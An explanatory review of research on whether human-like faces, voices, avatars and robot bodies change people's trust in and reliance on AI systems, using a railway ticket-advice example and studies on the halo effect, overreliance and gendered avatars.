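# How human-like faces, voices and bodies affect trust in the competence of AI systems

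## What trust, reliance and human likeness mean and how they are measured

People often judge how capable a machine is partly by how human it looks, sounds and acts. Designers give AI systems natural-sounding voices and animated faces, and companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing robots for homes and workplaces (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*). Most people cannot inspect how such a machine works, so they have to judge its competence from what they can see and hear. Psychologists and robotics researchers study whether human-like features change that judgement, and whether the change leaves people better or worse at using the machine.

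Human likeness is only one source of trust, because people also defer to machines that have no face or voice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Any claim about how faces and bodies affect trust therefore needs a comparison with an equally capable machine that has no human-like features.

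Suppose a railway company uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies, to tell passengers whether a ticket is valid on a given train. Its answers are right four times in five. The company gives the same answers in writing on its website, through a talking face on a station screen, and through a humanoid robot in the main hall. Passengers should trust the answers equally in all three forms, because the same model produces them and makes the same mistakes. If their trust differs between the forms, the cause must be how the answers are delivered.

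A body can also change what a system is able to do. A robot in a noisy hall may mishear the question, and trust in it should then fall. Experimenters who want to isolate the effect of appearance therefore have to hold the answers constant. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind, in which participants talked with the same two models either through voice alone or through a virtual human. They rated their trust at 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 for the virtual human, so a more human-like form does not always raise trust. The gap was small compared with the spread of the ratings (standard deviations of 1.76 and 1.50). Participants also rated the voice-only version as more effective, at 8.15 against 7.2.

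### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether the person follows or overrides a machine's advice. Reliance also depends on the person's intentions and circumstances, so it does not always match their trust. For example, a passenger may trust a robot at a station but walk past it because there is a queue, or distrust it but use it because the ticket office has closed.

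Trust, by this definition, requires the possibility of harm. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, list four situations that make people vulnerable to a robot: depending on it without knowing how competent it is, giving it personal information, playing a game with it for money, and standing close to it when it is large and heavy. The passenger depends on the robot's competence and risks a fine. Laboratory volunteers who lose nothing from a wrong answer have little need to trust in this sense, which limits what many experiments can show.

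Trust is something a person has in a machine, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the machine itself. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers cannot infer one from the other, because trust also depends on the user, the setting and the user's feelings.

### Human likeness, anthropomorphism and embodiment

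Human likeness is a property of the design, such as a face, voice, body or manner that resembles a person's. Anthropomorphism is the observer's response of attributing human traits or a mind to something that is not human. A human-like design may not produce this response, and people can anthropomorphise a plain text program. Much of the literature uses "anthropomorphic" for both the design and the response, which makes it easy to assume that one always produces the other.

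Anthropomorphism is also distinct from trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. Warmth and cognitive empathy (a grasp of what another person thinks and feels) predicted both anthropomorphism and trust, while competence predicted trust but not anthropomorphism.

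Embodiment means giving an AI system a body, either a physical one or one drawn on a screen. An avatar is a drawn, animated or photorealistic figure that represents the system on a screen or in virtual reality. Physical presence means the machine is in the room with the person. The talking face in the station has a kind of embodiment without physical presence, and the robot has both. An experiment that compares the robot with the website therefore changes several things at once, so it cannot by itself show which of them mattered.

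### When trust is well placed

Lee and See describe three properties of trust that fits a machine's ability.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. If the ticket model gets four out of five answers right, a passenger who expects that accuracy has well-calibrated trust in it.

Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in ability. Suppose the company replaces its model with one that is right 95 times in 100, and later with one that is right 60 times in 100. If passengers expect the first to be right 82 times and the second 78 times, their trust has poor resolution.

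Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If a model answers questions about ordinary tickets well but questions about group discounts poorly, a passenger whose trust has functional specificity will believe its answers about ordinary tickets and check those about group discounts. If the passenger's trust also has temporal specificity, they will be more careful during a strike, when the rules change from hour to hour. Trust can be well calibrated on average and still lack specificity. If the system is 80% accurate overall, someone who expects 80% accuracy on every question is right about the system as a whole but trusts its answers about group discounts too much.

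Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, adopts a later definition from Wagner and Nayyar, under which a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance that its recommendation is faulty, the harm that could follow, or both. By this definition, a passenger who correctly estimates that one in five of a robot's answers is wrong still overtrusts it if they forget that a mistake about the last train would mean a night in the station.

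### Four possible outcomes

Overtrust is a state of mind, while overreliance is the corresponding behaviour of accepting a machine's advice or action when it is wrong. To detect overreliance, researchers have to sort decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it.

In this invented example, 100 passengers each ask the ticket model one yes-or-no question, and it answers 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. The figures below compare how passengers respond to the website with two ways they might respond to the robot.

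| Outcome | Website | Robot, passengers still check | Robot, passengers stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 56 | 72 | 64 |
| Right advice, rejected | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| *All advice accepted* | *64* | *80* | *80* |
| *Correct final decisions* | *68* | *84* | *68* |

Acceptance rises from 64 to 80 in both robot columns, and a questionnaire might well show the same increase in trust for both. But the passengers who still check accept more answers only because they reject fewer good ones. They trusted the website too little, and the robot brought their trust closer to the system's real ability, so a rise in trust is not in itself overtrust.

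The passengers who stop checking accept 80% of the right answers, up from 70%, and 80% of the wrong ones, up from 40%, so they no longer distinguish between the two. Because their final decisions are correct 68 times in 100, the same as on the website, a researcher who recorded only final accuracy would miss this change. Comparing the two acceptance rates shows whether a rise in trust is useful or harmful.

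A display that leads people to accept more right advice may also lead them to accept more wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only an overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, each with a written explanation. The second group accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), and also wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%). The increase for wrong advice is less certain, because the differences in its acceptance across all four displays in the experiment were not statistically significant.

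Correct decisions still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was good. Someone who accepted all of the advice would have scored 75%, higher than any group's average, but would have caught no errors. None of this involved a face or a voice. An experimenter who finds the same pattern with an avatar still has to show that the avatar caused it, and that other kinds of richer presentation would not have the same effect.

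Mishra and colleagues also observe that people need cues that vary from case to case to decide which advice to accept and which to reject. A face usually accompanies every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help people spot the wrong ones unless its expression or tone changes with the system's actual uncertainty.

### Questionnaires

The simplest way to measure how people respond to a machine is to ask them. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) proposed five short questionnaires for robots, called Godspeed. Each item is a five-point scale between two opposites, such as machinelike/humanlike for anthropomorphism, dead/alive for animacy, unfriendly/friendly for likeability, incompetent/competent for perceived intelligence, and anxious/relaxed for perceived safety.

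None of the five Godspeed scales measures trust. Perceived intelligence is the closest to a judgement of competence, while perceived safety measures how the person feels near the robot. Higher scores for a humanoid do not show that people would take its advice.

The scales are popular but have not been thoroughly validated. Their creators showed that answers within each scale tend to agree, and advised researchers to use the scores only to compare robots, not as absolute values. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists 13 steps for developing a scale and counts 4 as completed for these questionnaires. One missing step is a test of whether the items really fall into separate groups. *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024), which compares a humanoid robot with an on-screen human avatar, adds that experimenters often drop some of the scales, which makes results harder to compare.

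A person who likes a robot may rate it higher on every quality, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports an internal consistency of 0.97, out of a maximum of 1, across the Godspeed ratings and a measure of satisfaction combined. Long questionnaires raise this statistic, so the figure is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests caution about treating ratings of "friendly" and "competent" as independent.

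### Switching and following

Behaviour measures reliance more directly, but people can accept advice without relying on it. A passenger who already believed that the ticket was valid has not necessarily relied on the robot that confirmed it. Many experimenters therefore record a participant's first answer, show the advice, and then let the participant change the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

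Researchers can measure reliance by comparing people's answers before and after they see the machine's. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the machine's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the machine's answer. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Neither measures whether following the advice was wise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme, which covers only cases where either the person's first answer or the machine's is right, but not both. The person should switch if the machine is right, while switching away from a correct first answer counts as overreliance.

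Experimenters can also watch whether people physically follow a robot. Holbrook and colleagues place participants in a virtual-reality emergency and record how far they follow a robot's bad directions when better exits are close by. In a comparison group, the robot shuts down as the emergency begins, which shows what people do without its guidance. The researchers call following a measure of overtrust, but strictly it measures overreliance, from which they infer overtrust.

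### Why ratings and behaviour disagree

Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. They cite a 1993 study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on complacency, a general tendency to trust automation. While the machine's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%, the opposite of what their scores would suggest.

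People usually fill in questionnaires after the encounter, and Bartneck and colleagues warn that they may then reconstruct what they felt or give a socially acceptable answer. A rating also covers the whole encounter, whereas reliance consists of separate decisions, so a person can rate a system highly while rejecting exactly the answers they should reject.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous measure of trust, because a participant may follow a robot out of politeness or because the experiment seems to require it. Holbrook and colleagues try to rule this out by having the robot tell people beforehand that they are free to go anywhere. Behaviour still deserves more weight than ratings for questions about safety, because harm comes from what people do, but ratings help to explain why they did it.

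### Robots with a hidden operator

In many experiments, a hidden researcher controls what the robot says or does while the participant believes it is autonomous. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain in the story. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the operator is in a control room and the participant sits next door, at eye level with the robot. The experimenters could change the robot's face and voice between conversations.

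The method lets researchers give two different bodies identical words and mistakes, as the railway example requires. But it complicates the measurement of calibration, because if a person is composing the replies, a participant who credits the robot with human understanding is in a sense correct. When researchers script the errors, they also decide how obvious those errors are, so people may not catch errors in a real product at the same rate. These concerns extend beyond robots, since 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI.

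Language models now make it practical to test working systems. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* combined Godspeed ratings with a count of the failures in each interaction. Such failures are more realistic than scripted ones, but they can vary between participants and between bodies. If people trust one design more than another, it may be partly because that design worked better.

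## Why a human appearance leads people to infer competence

Passengers may trust answers about fares more when they come from a talking face on a station screen than when the same answers appear on a website, even though the face is no evidence of how accurate the AI system is. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people infer competence from a human appearance, and these make different predictions about what happens after people see the system make mistakes.

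### From a cue to a belief about ability

People infer competence from human-like cues in three steps. They notice a cue, such as eyes or a voice. They then attribute a mind to the machine, or treat it as filling a social role such as clerk or guide. Finally, they credit it with an ability they have never seen it use. A passenger might hear a machine's calm voice, think of ticket clerks they have met, and assume that the machine understands group discounts because a clerk would.

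*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) describes the first two steps and adds a feedback loop. What people attribute to a robot affects how they interpret its behaviour, and the behaviour then strengthens or weakens the attribution. In their example, a robot with eyes moves away when someone approaches. One observer may think it is frightened, while another may think it is politely giving way, which credits the robot with a knowledge of manners.

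People don't always infer an ability from a human-like feature. Phillips and de Visser point out that someone who knows how robots work may realise that a robot's "eyes" are there to put people at ease and play no part in its vision. Untrained users are less likely to know which features are functional, so they may infer more from them.

Different human-like features also suggest different abilities. Phillips and de Visser cite research in which people credited robots with feelings, social understanding and moral judgement because of their faces, and with physical abilities because of their arms, legs and hands. A face may therefore raise people's estimates of some abilities but not others.

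### When people see a mind in a machine

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three conditions that make people more likely to anthropomorphise.

The first reason is that knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that can prompt this.

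The second is the need to understand and predict what something will do. A passenger who cannot tell why a robot has stopped in the middle of the hall may decide it is confused or wants something.

The third is a need for company. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* explains that people who want social connection look for it and may invent it where there is none.

Only the first condition depends mainly on the machine's appearance. The same face should seem more human to a passenger who is lonely or baffled by the robot than to one who is neither. Similarly, *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) found that judgements about a group's mind depended on the observer's motives as well as the group's features, although it studied groups of people and not machines.

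If a robot's erratic behaviour makes people search harder for an explanation, they may attribute more of a mind to it just when its mistakes should make them trust it less.

People can see a mind in something without thinking it competent. Most people believe that a toddler has a mind, for example, but few would trust one to give correct information about train fares. The three-factor theory explains the second step of the inference, but not the third.

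### Computers as social actors

People may also treat a machine as a social partner without believing that it has a mind. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied social rules to computers without thinking about it. They were polite to the computers, returned their favours and applied gender stereotypes to them. Researchers call this idea "Computers Are Social Actors".

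One finding was that people thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. A television set has no face, so a role alone can raise people's expectations.

Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism could not explain their results. On their account, passengers could trust a robot dressed as a railway clerk partly because of what they expect from clerks, even if they would say that the robot has no thoughts. A questionnaire about whether the robot seems conscious or human-like would then miss part of the reason for their trust.

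### The halo effect

Another explanation is the halo effect, in which liking a machine raises people's opinion of its ability. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920. According to *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), he believed people could not keep their overall feelings about a person out of their judgements of specific qualities.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to fill gaps in what they know, for example by assuming that a friendly politician is also honest. In the strong form, the impression changes how they judge something they have enough information to assess for themselves.

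A correlation between two ratings cannot establish either form. People with pleasant personalities might be better looking on average, so raters who scored them highly on both could be right. Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran an experiment in which the same man presented himself in two different ways.

In one study, 118 students each watched one of two seven-minute interviews with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a marked accent. He was enthusiastic and respectful of his students in one interview, but cold and distrustful in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. Students who saw the warm version rated their liking for him at 5.48 out of 8, compared with 3.18 among those who saw the cold one.

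Most people who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the great majority of the second group disliked it.

To check whether he had simply smiled more in the warm interview, the researchers showed both recordings without sound to another 34 students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in each. What he said had therefore changed how the original students judged his appearance.

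The students were unaware of this. Most of the students the researchers asked said that their liking for him had not affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version even got the direction of influence backwards, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

This is good evidence for the strong form, but the students did not rate the lecturer's competence. His manner also affected how they judged his looks, whereas the concern about machines is that looks affect judgements of competence. A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to that concern. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed the writer was an attractive woman rather than an unattractive one. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor, even though the students could judge its quality for themselves.

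For the ticket model, the weak form predicts that a likeable face will raise passengers' expectations before they know how accurate the answers are, and that this advantage will shrink as they learn more. The strong form predicts that the advantage will persist after they have seen the mistakes. If Landy and Sigall's result carries over to machines, a likeable face would most improve people's opinion of the worst answers, which are the ones they most need to reject.

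The halo effect depends on liking, so it does not require a human appearance. A charming cartoon dog should produce it too, and an unpleasant human face should lower people's opinion of the machine. Asking passengers whether the face influenced them would provide little evidence, because the lecturer's students did not notice what had influenced them.

### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists often describe impressions of other people along two dimensions, warmth (apparent good intentions) and competence (apparent ability to act on them). Either can lead to trust, since a passenger may rely on a robot because it seems to want to help or because it seems to know the rules. A halo effect would occur if a machine's warmth also made it seem more competent.

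Kadambi and colleagues varied these qualities separately. Their 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, talked with a text chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers instructed the language model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence to about half of the participants, and varied cognitive empathy and affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings) for the rest. The table shows the change in average ratings, on a seven-point scale, from the minimal to the maximal level.

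| Quality increased | Perceived human likeness | Trust | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Competence | no reliable change | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no reliable change | no reliable change |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust. When the chatbot was more competent, participants also found it more useful and less frustrating, and felt closer and more similar to it.

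Warmth made the chatbot seem slightly more competent, as a halo effect would predict. The reverse effect was larger, with higher competence increasing perceived warmth by 0.86 points. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but did not raise trust or perceived competence.

The experiment has two limits as a test of the halo effect. The warmer wording may also have made the replies slightly more helpful, in which case the higher competence rating was partly deserved. The chatbot had no face, and people may respond differently to warmth in a face than to warmth in text.

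Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, tested whether a machine must seem human before it can seem warm or competent. They combined 1,191 results from customer-service research that compared machines with human staff. A statistical model in which impressions of human likeness, warmth and competence arise side by side fitted the data well, but one in which perceived human likeness produces the other two did not.

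Customers rated machines well below human staff on human likeness (a standardised effect of −0.60, where zero means no difference), but only slightly below them on competence (−0.13). For tasks that could embarrass the customer or hurt their self-esteem, such as private tutoring, the gap in competence ratings disappeared.

This weakens the idea that human likeness is a necessary step towards perceived competence. A halo effect could still be at work, because the better-fitting model allowed the three ratings to rise and fall together without explaining why. Only four of the results linked perceived human likeness with perceived competence. The comparison was also between machines and people, so it cannot show what happens when designers add a face to a machine.

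### Attributing intelligence and attributing feelings

People may believe that a machine can reason and remember, that it can feel pleasure and fear, or both. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined which of these beliefs is associated with taking the machine's advice.

In one study, 410 American adults judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering, they saw advice that was labelled as ChatGPT's but actually came from earlier participants, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers. When the advice differed from their first answer, participants switched to it 58% of the time.

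On a 100-point scale, participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 on average and its feelings at 12. Those who attributed more intelligence to it took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feelings to it took its advice slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people may expect an emotional system to be biased or unpredictable. They add that people might favour a system with feelings if the question were about a relationship rather than populations.

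People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match), but they were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10). A researcher using only a questionnaire could have concluded that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people rely on it more.

People's ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence were unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, even among those who gave their ratings after seeing it. This suggests that they had formed their beliefs about its intelligence before the task. Colombatto and colleagues did not design the task to study learning, however, so the result does not show that people ignore evidence of mistakes.

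These are correlations, and people who already like using AI may both think it is intelligent and take its advice. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed people's beliefs experimentally in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video.

The companion video raised ratings of the models' cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, to 5.00 out of 7, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. It also raised ratings of their emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. But it did not raise trust, and people who saw it trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77).

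Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample in which 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model. Half of the model's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with the model about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. But the machine video made its viewers more careful with self-contradictory answers, which they accepted 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants.

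If believing that a model can reason makes people follow it, the companion video should have increased reliance. The change in belief may have been too small to measurably affect reliance, or the link that Colombatto and colleagues found may have another cause. Using the model also weakened the video's influence. People who had seen the companion video rated the model's cognitive abilities at 5.83 before the questions and 5.41 after them, which fits the feedback loop that Phillips and de Visser describe.

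### Rival explanations

The halo effect has four main rivals.

People may be making a reasonable inference from the machine's form. A robot with hands can probably pick things up, and a company that has built an expressive face may also have invested in the software behind it. Such inferences can still be wrong. People who speak fluently usually understand what they are saying, but a language model can explain a fare rule fluently and get it wrong.

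The other three rivals can change what people say or do without changing their beliefs about competence.

Conformity means going along with others to fit in. Nass et al. predicted that people would treat computers as teammates and feel affiliated with them, which could create some of the same pressure to agree.

Politeness can inflate ratings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) cite an experiment in which people evaluated a computer tutor more favourably in its presence than away from it.

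Deference to authority means following whoever, or whatever, appears to be in charge, as people might when a robot directs them during an evacuation.

An experiment at the railway station could distinguish between these explanations. The company would present the same answers, with the same mistakes, through a likeable human face, an unlikeable human face, a likeable cartoon animal and plain text. It would also vary who collects the ratings, whether passengers give them in private, and whether the display carries an official badge.

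| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Halo effect | The likeable animal raises judged accuracy as much as the likeable human face, and the unlikeable human face lowers it |
| Inference from form | Both human faces raise expectations of related abilities, such as noticing that a passenger is confused, but not of unrelated ones |
| Conformity | Passengers agree with the machine in front of it or other people, but return to their own answers in private |
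| Politeness | The machine's higher ratings disappear when a different device collects them |
| Deference to authority | The badge increases acceptance of the answers, even when they appear as plain text |

More than one of these results could occur together, since a passenger can both like a face and draw a sensible inference from it. The evidence fits inference from form somewhat better than a general halo effect, because people distinguish between kinds of ability. They infer different capacities from faces and bodies, and people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT were not more likely to take its advice. Warmth had a small effect on perceived competence, so a halo effect may also contribute. None of these experiments varied likeability and human likeness separately while holding the machine's answers constant.

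A further test would be to tell passengers that the model gets one answer in five wrong and show them which answers those were. If they were using the face only to fill a gap in their knowledge, their estimates of the model's accuracy should now be the same for every display. If they still privately rate the model as more accurate when it has the likeable face, that would be evidence for the strong form of the halo effect.

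## Faces, avatars and voices

People judge a stranger's competence very quickly from the face alone. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, Todorov et al. (2005) showed participants photographs of the winner and runner-up in each of a set of US Congressional races and asked which looked more competent. The researchers discarded any answer where the participant recognised either face, so the judgements rested on appearance alone.

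The candidate who looked more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House of Representatives races, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Judgements collected before the 2004 elections predicted the results about as accurately as judgements for past elections did.

In another experiment, 40 participants saw each pair of faces for one second and answered in about a second, and their choices still matched 67.6% of the Senate results. Princeton University's *Snap judgments decide a face's character, psychologist finds* (2006) describes five experiments by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov in which even judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated highly with those made without a time limit.

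Todorov et al.'s results count against a simple halo effect, in which participants prefer some faces and rate them higher on everything. Participants rated seven traits, which fell into three groups: competence (with intelligence and leadership), trust (honesty and trustworthiness) and likability (with charisma). Only the competence group predicted the margin of victory, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlations for trust and likability were −0.09 and −0.17, neither distinguishable from zero. A face can therefore look capable without looking honest or likeable.

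Further information seems to weaken the first impression without removing it. When participants chose whom they would vote for from the photographs alone, their choices correlated at 0.83 with judgements of competence. The correlation was 0.56 for real votes, cast by people who knew more about the candidates. Todorov et al. suggest that people form the impression quickly and without effort, but that correcting it takes attention and usually starts from the impression. If the same is true of machines, a passenger hurrying for a train is less likely to correct a first impression of a talking face than one with time to think.

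Todorov et al. also note that there is no good evidence that people judge character accurately from faces. People have even less basis for judging an AI model by its avatar's face, because a designer can put any face on any model.

These experiments measured perceived competence and votes, and involved no machines. They compared human faces with each other, so they cannot show whether passengers would trust a face more than text. But they suggest that the result of an avatar experiment could depend on which face the researchers chose.

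### AI colleagues in a virtual office

In a study published in October 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick compared a human-like figure with two less human-like designs. Tilo (2026) reports in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* that 189 people worked with AI assistants that all used the same language model. The Chinese news report *研究：人类更喜好拟人形象AI智能体，但也存在“性别”偏见* (IT之家, 2026) describes the participants as knowledge workers.

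Participants did office tasks in virtual reality with three AI assistants. These were a text chat window, a desk robot with no face or movement, and a human figure who sat beside the participant. The human figure was either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. Participants rated the assistants and divided real money between themselves and the assistants (Landymore, 2026, *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*).

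Participants gave the human figures more trust, credit for the work and money than the chat window or the desk robot. They rated the chat window and the robot similarly for trust and credit. Since the robot had a body but no face, this suggests that a drawn body alone does not raise trust. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of a face, because the human figures also had human bodies and sat next to the participants.

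Each participant encountered all three designs and could compare them directly. People who use only one assistant at work cannot make that comparison, so its design may affect them less.

Participants paid Johanna 10.25% less than Johan for the same work, and both women and men did so. They also rated her as less human-like, but trust and credit did not differ significantly, so the trust ratings alone would not have revealed the bias.

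Participants did not seem aware of these influences. They said they had no preference for male or female attributes, and many denied that the human-like designs had swayed them. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's lecturer experiment were also unaware of what had shaped their ratings.

A gender label may be enough to change behaviour. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025) describes a study in which 402 people exploited AI partners labelled female and distrusted those labelled male, much as they did with human partners. This kind of distrust is about whether a partner will behave fairly, whereas trust in an office assistant depends more on whether it can do the work. That may be why the Limerick participants trusted Johan and Johanna about equally.

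The Limerick study measured participants' stated trust and how they paid the assistants. Payment is not a measure of reliance, since a participant could reward Johan generously and still check every line of his work. The reported results do not include how often participants accepted wrong answers.

The virtual-office study at least gave people an assistant to work with. NEOMA's *Embedding AI in the workplace* discusses a 2025 study by Mirowska and Arsenyan on how an AI teammate's appearance affects initial trust, and cautions that participants' responses do not reflect real work experience. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes another virtual-office study, with white-collar workers in Switzerland. It also compared three types of AI agent, but looked at emotional responses.

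### Celebrity faces

Changing whose face an avatar has can also affect how capable it seems. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two customer service experiments on "digital twins", avatars that copy a specific person's identity. People judged an agent to be more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it looked like a celebrity, although its underlying performance was identical.

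*Celebrity at Your Service*, an earlier conference paper from the same line of research, used a digital version of the actor Hugh Jackman. The more participants saw the agent as a celebrity, the higher they rated its ability, benevolence and integrity, and the more they intended to use the service. Because this result partly compares participants' ratings with each other, people who already liked the agent may have rated it higher on all of them.

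A halo effect fits this result better than inference from form, because fame as an actor is no evidence of skill at customer service. People seem to have carried their good impression of the celebrity over to an unrelated ability. In the election result, by contrast, likability did not predict votes. This may be because participants did not know the politicians, whereas people already have feelings about a celebrity.

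The celebrity effect is also separate from the effect of human likeness. If a company replaced a text chatbot with a digital Hugh Jackman and trust rose, it could not tell how much of the rise came from the human face and how much from the fame. A more useful test of the celebrity effect compares two digital humans, one of which looks like somebody famous.

In the same research, people reacted less negatively to a celebrity agent's mistakes, whether they believed a person or an AI system controlled the agent.

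How realistic a face looks may also affect trust. In a study described by Iowa State University (2023), people rated realistic digital humans as more trustworthy than cartoon versions, especially in three-dimensional virtual reality. This finding concerns stated trust, and because it compares two kinds of avatar, it doesn't show whether people trust either more than plain text.

### Avatars that give wrong answers

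None of the results so far show whether a face makes people worse at catching errors. The celebrity experiments included mistakes, but the reported findings are about how people felt towards the agent afterwards. Those feelings don't show whether people caught the mistakes, because a customer can notice a mistake and forgive it, or dislike an agent and still follow its bad advice.

To test directly whether a talking avatar affects trust, researchers could give one group answers as text and another group the same answers through the avatar. Some of the answers would be wrong, and the researchers would compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

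The stakes can be high because companies are using avatars where people cannot easily check the system. Lau et al. (2026) note in *Skin-Deep Bias* that AI tools for admissions and job interviews often use conversational agents with bodies. Applicants usually cannot find out whether such a system has assessed them correctly.

Researchers also need to separate reactions to an avatar from opinions about AI in general. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) offers one way to do this. Before the task, participants gave separate ratings, from 0 to 10, of how trustworthy, competent and fair an AI manager would be at deciding on awards. Researchers can use this baseline to measure how much an encounter with a particular design changes people's views. Separate ratings also help them avoid mistaking a judgement of fairness for one of competence.

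The evidence on stated trust is mixed. Participants in the peer-support comparison trusted a virtual human no more than voice alone, but the Limerick participants trusted human figures more than a chat window. The results may differ because a voice already makes a system seem fairly human, so adding a face changes little.

### Giving a machine a voice

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a voice.

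People trusted the self-driving car more than the ordinary one, and trusted it even more when it had the human-like features. The first difference reflects trust in the automation, since neither car in that comparison had those features, so only the second shows the effect of human likeness.

The simulation ended with an unavoidable accident caused by another driver. People in the car with a voice were calmer than people in the plain self-driving car, judging by their heart rates and how startled they looked, and they blamed the car less.

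The experiment measured stated trust, bodily reactions and blame. It did not measure acceptance of wrong answers, because the car itself made no mistake. Calmer passengers might also be slower to take over when a car makes a mistake, but the experiment did not test this. Because the name, gender and voice were combined, the effect of the voice alone cannot be determined from the results.

Later researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that human likeness raises trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, cites it alongside surveys in which people who see a system as more human-like also trust it more. The experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the surveys because the researchers chose which car each person used.

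Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effect of a voice more directly. They asked 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 to use what appeared to be a language model. Some only read its answers, while others also heard them spoken. The researchers also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system".

Compared with participants who only read the answers, those who also heard them thought the system was more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. Both groups had the written text, so the speech added no facts.

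The word "I" had a less consistent effect, making the information seem more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts the researchers tested. A company that removed "I" from its chatbot's answers might therefore see no change in trust.

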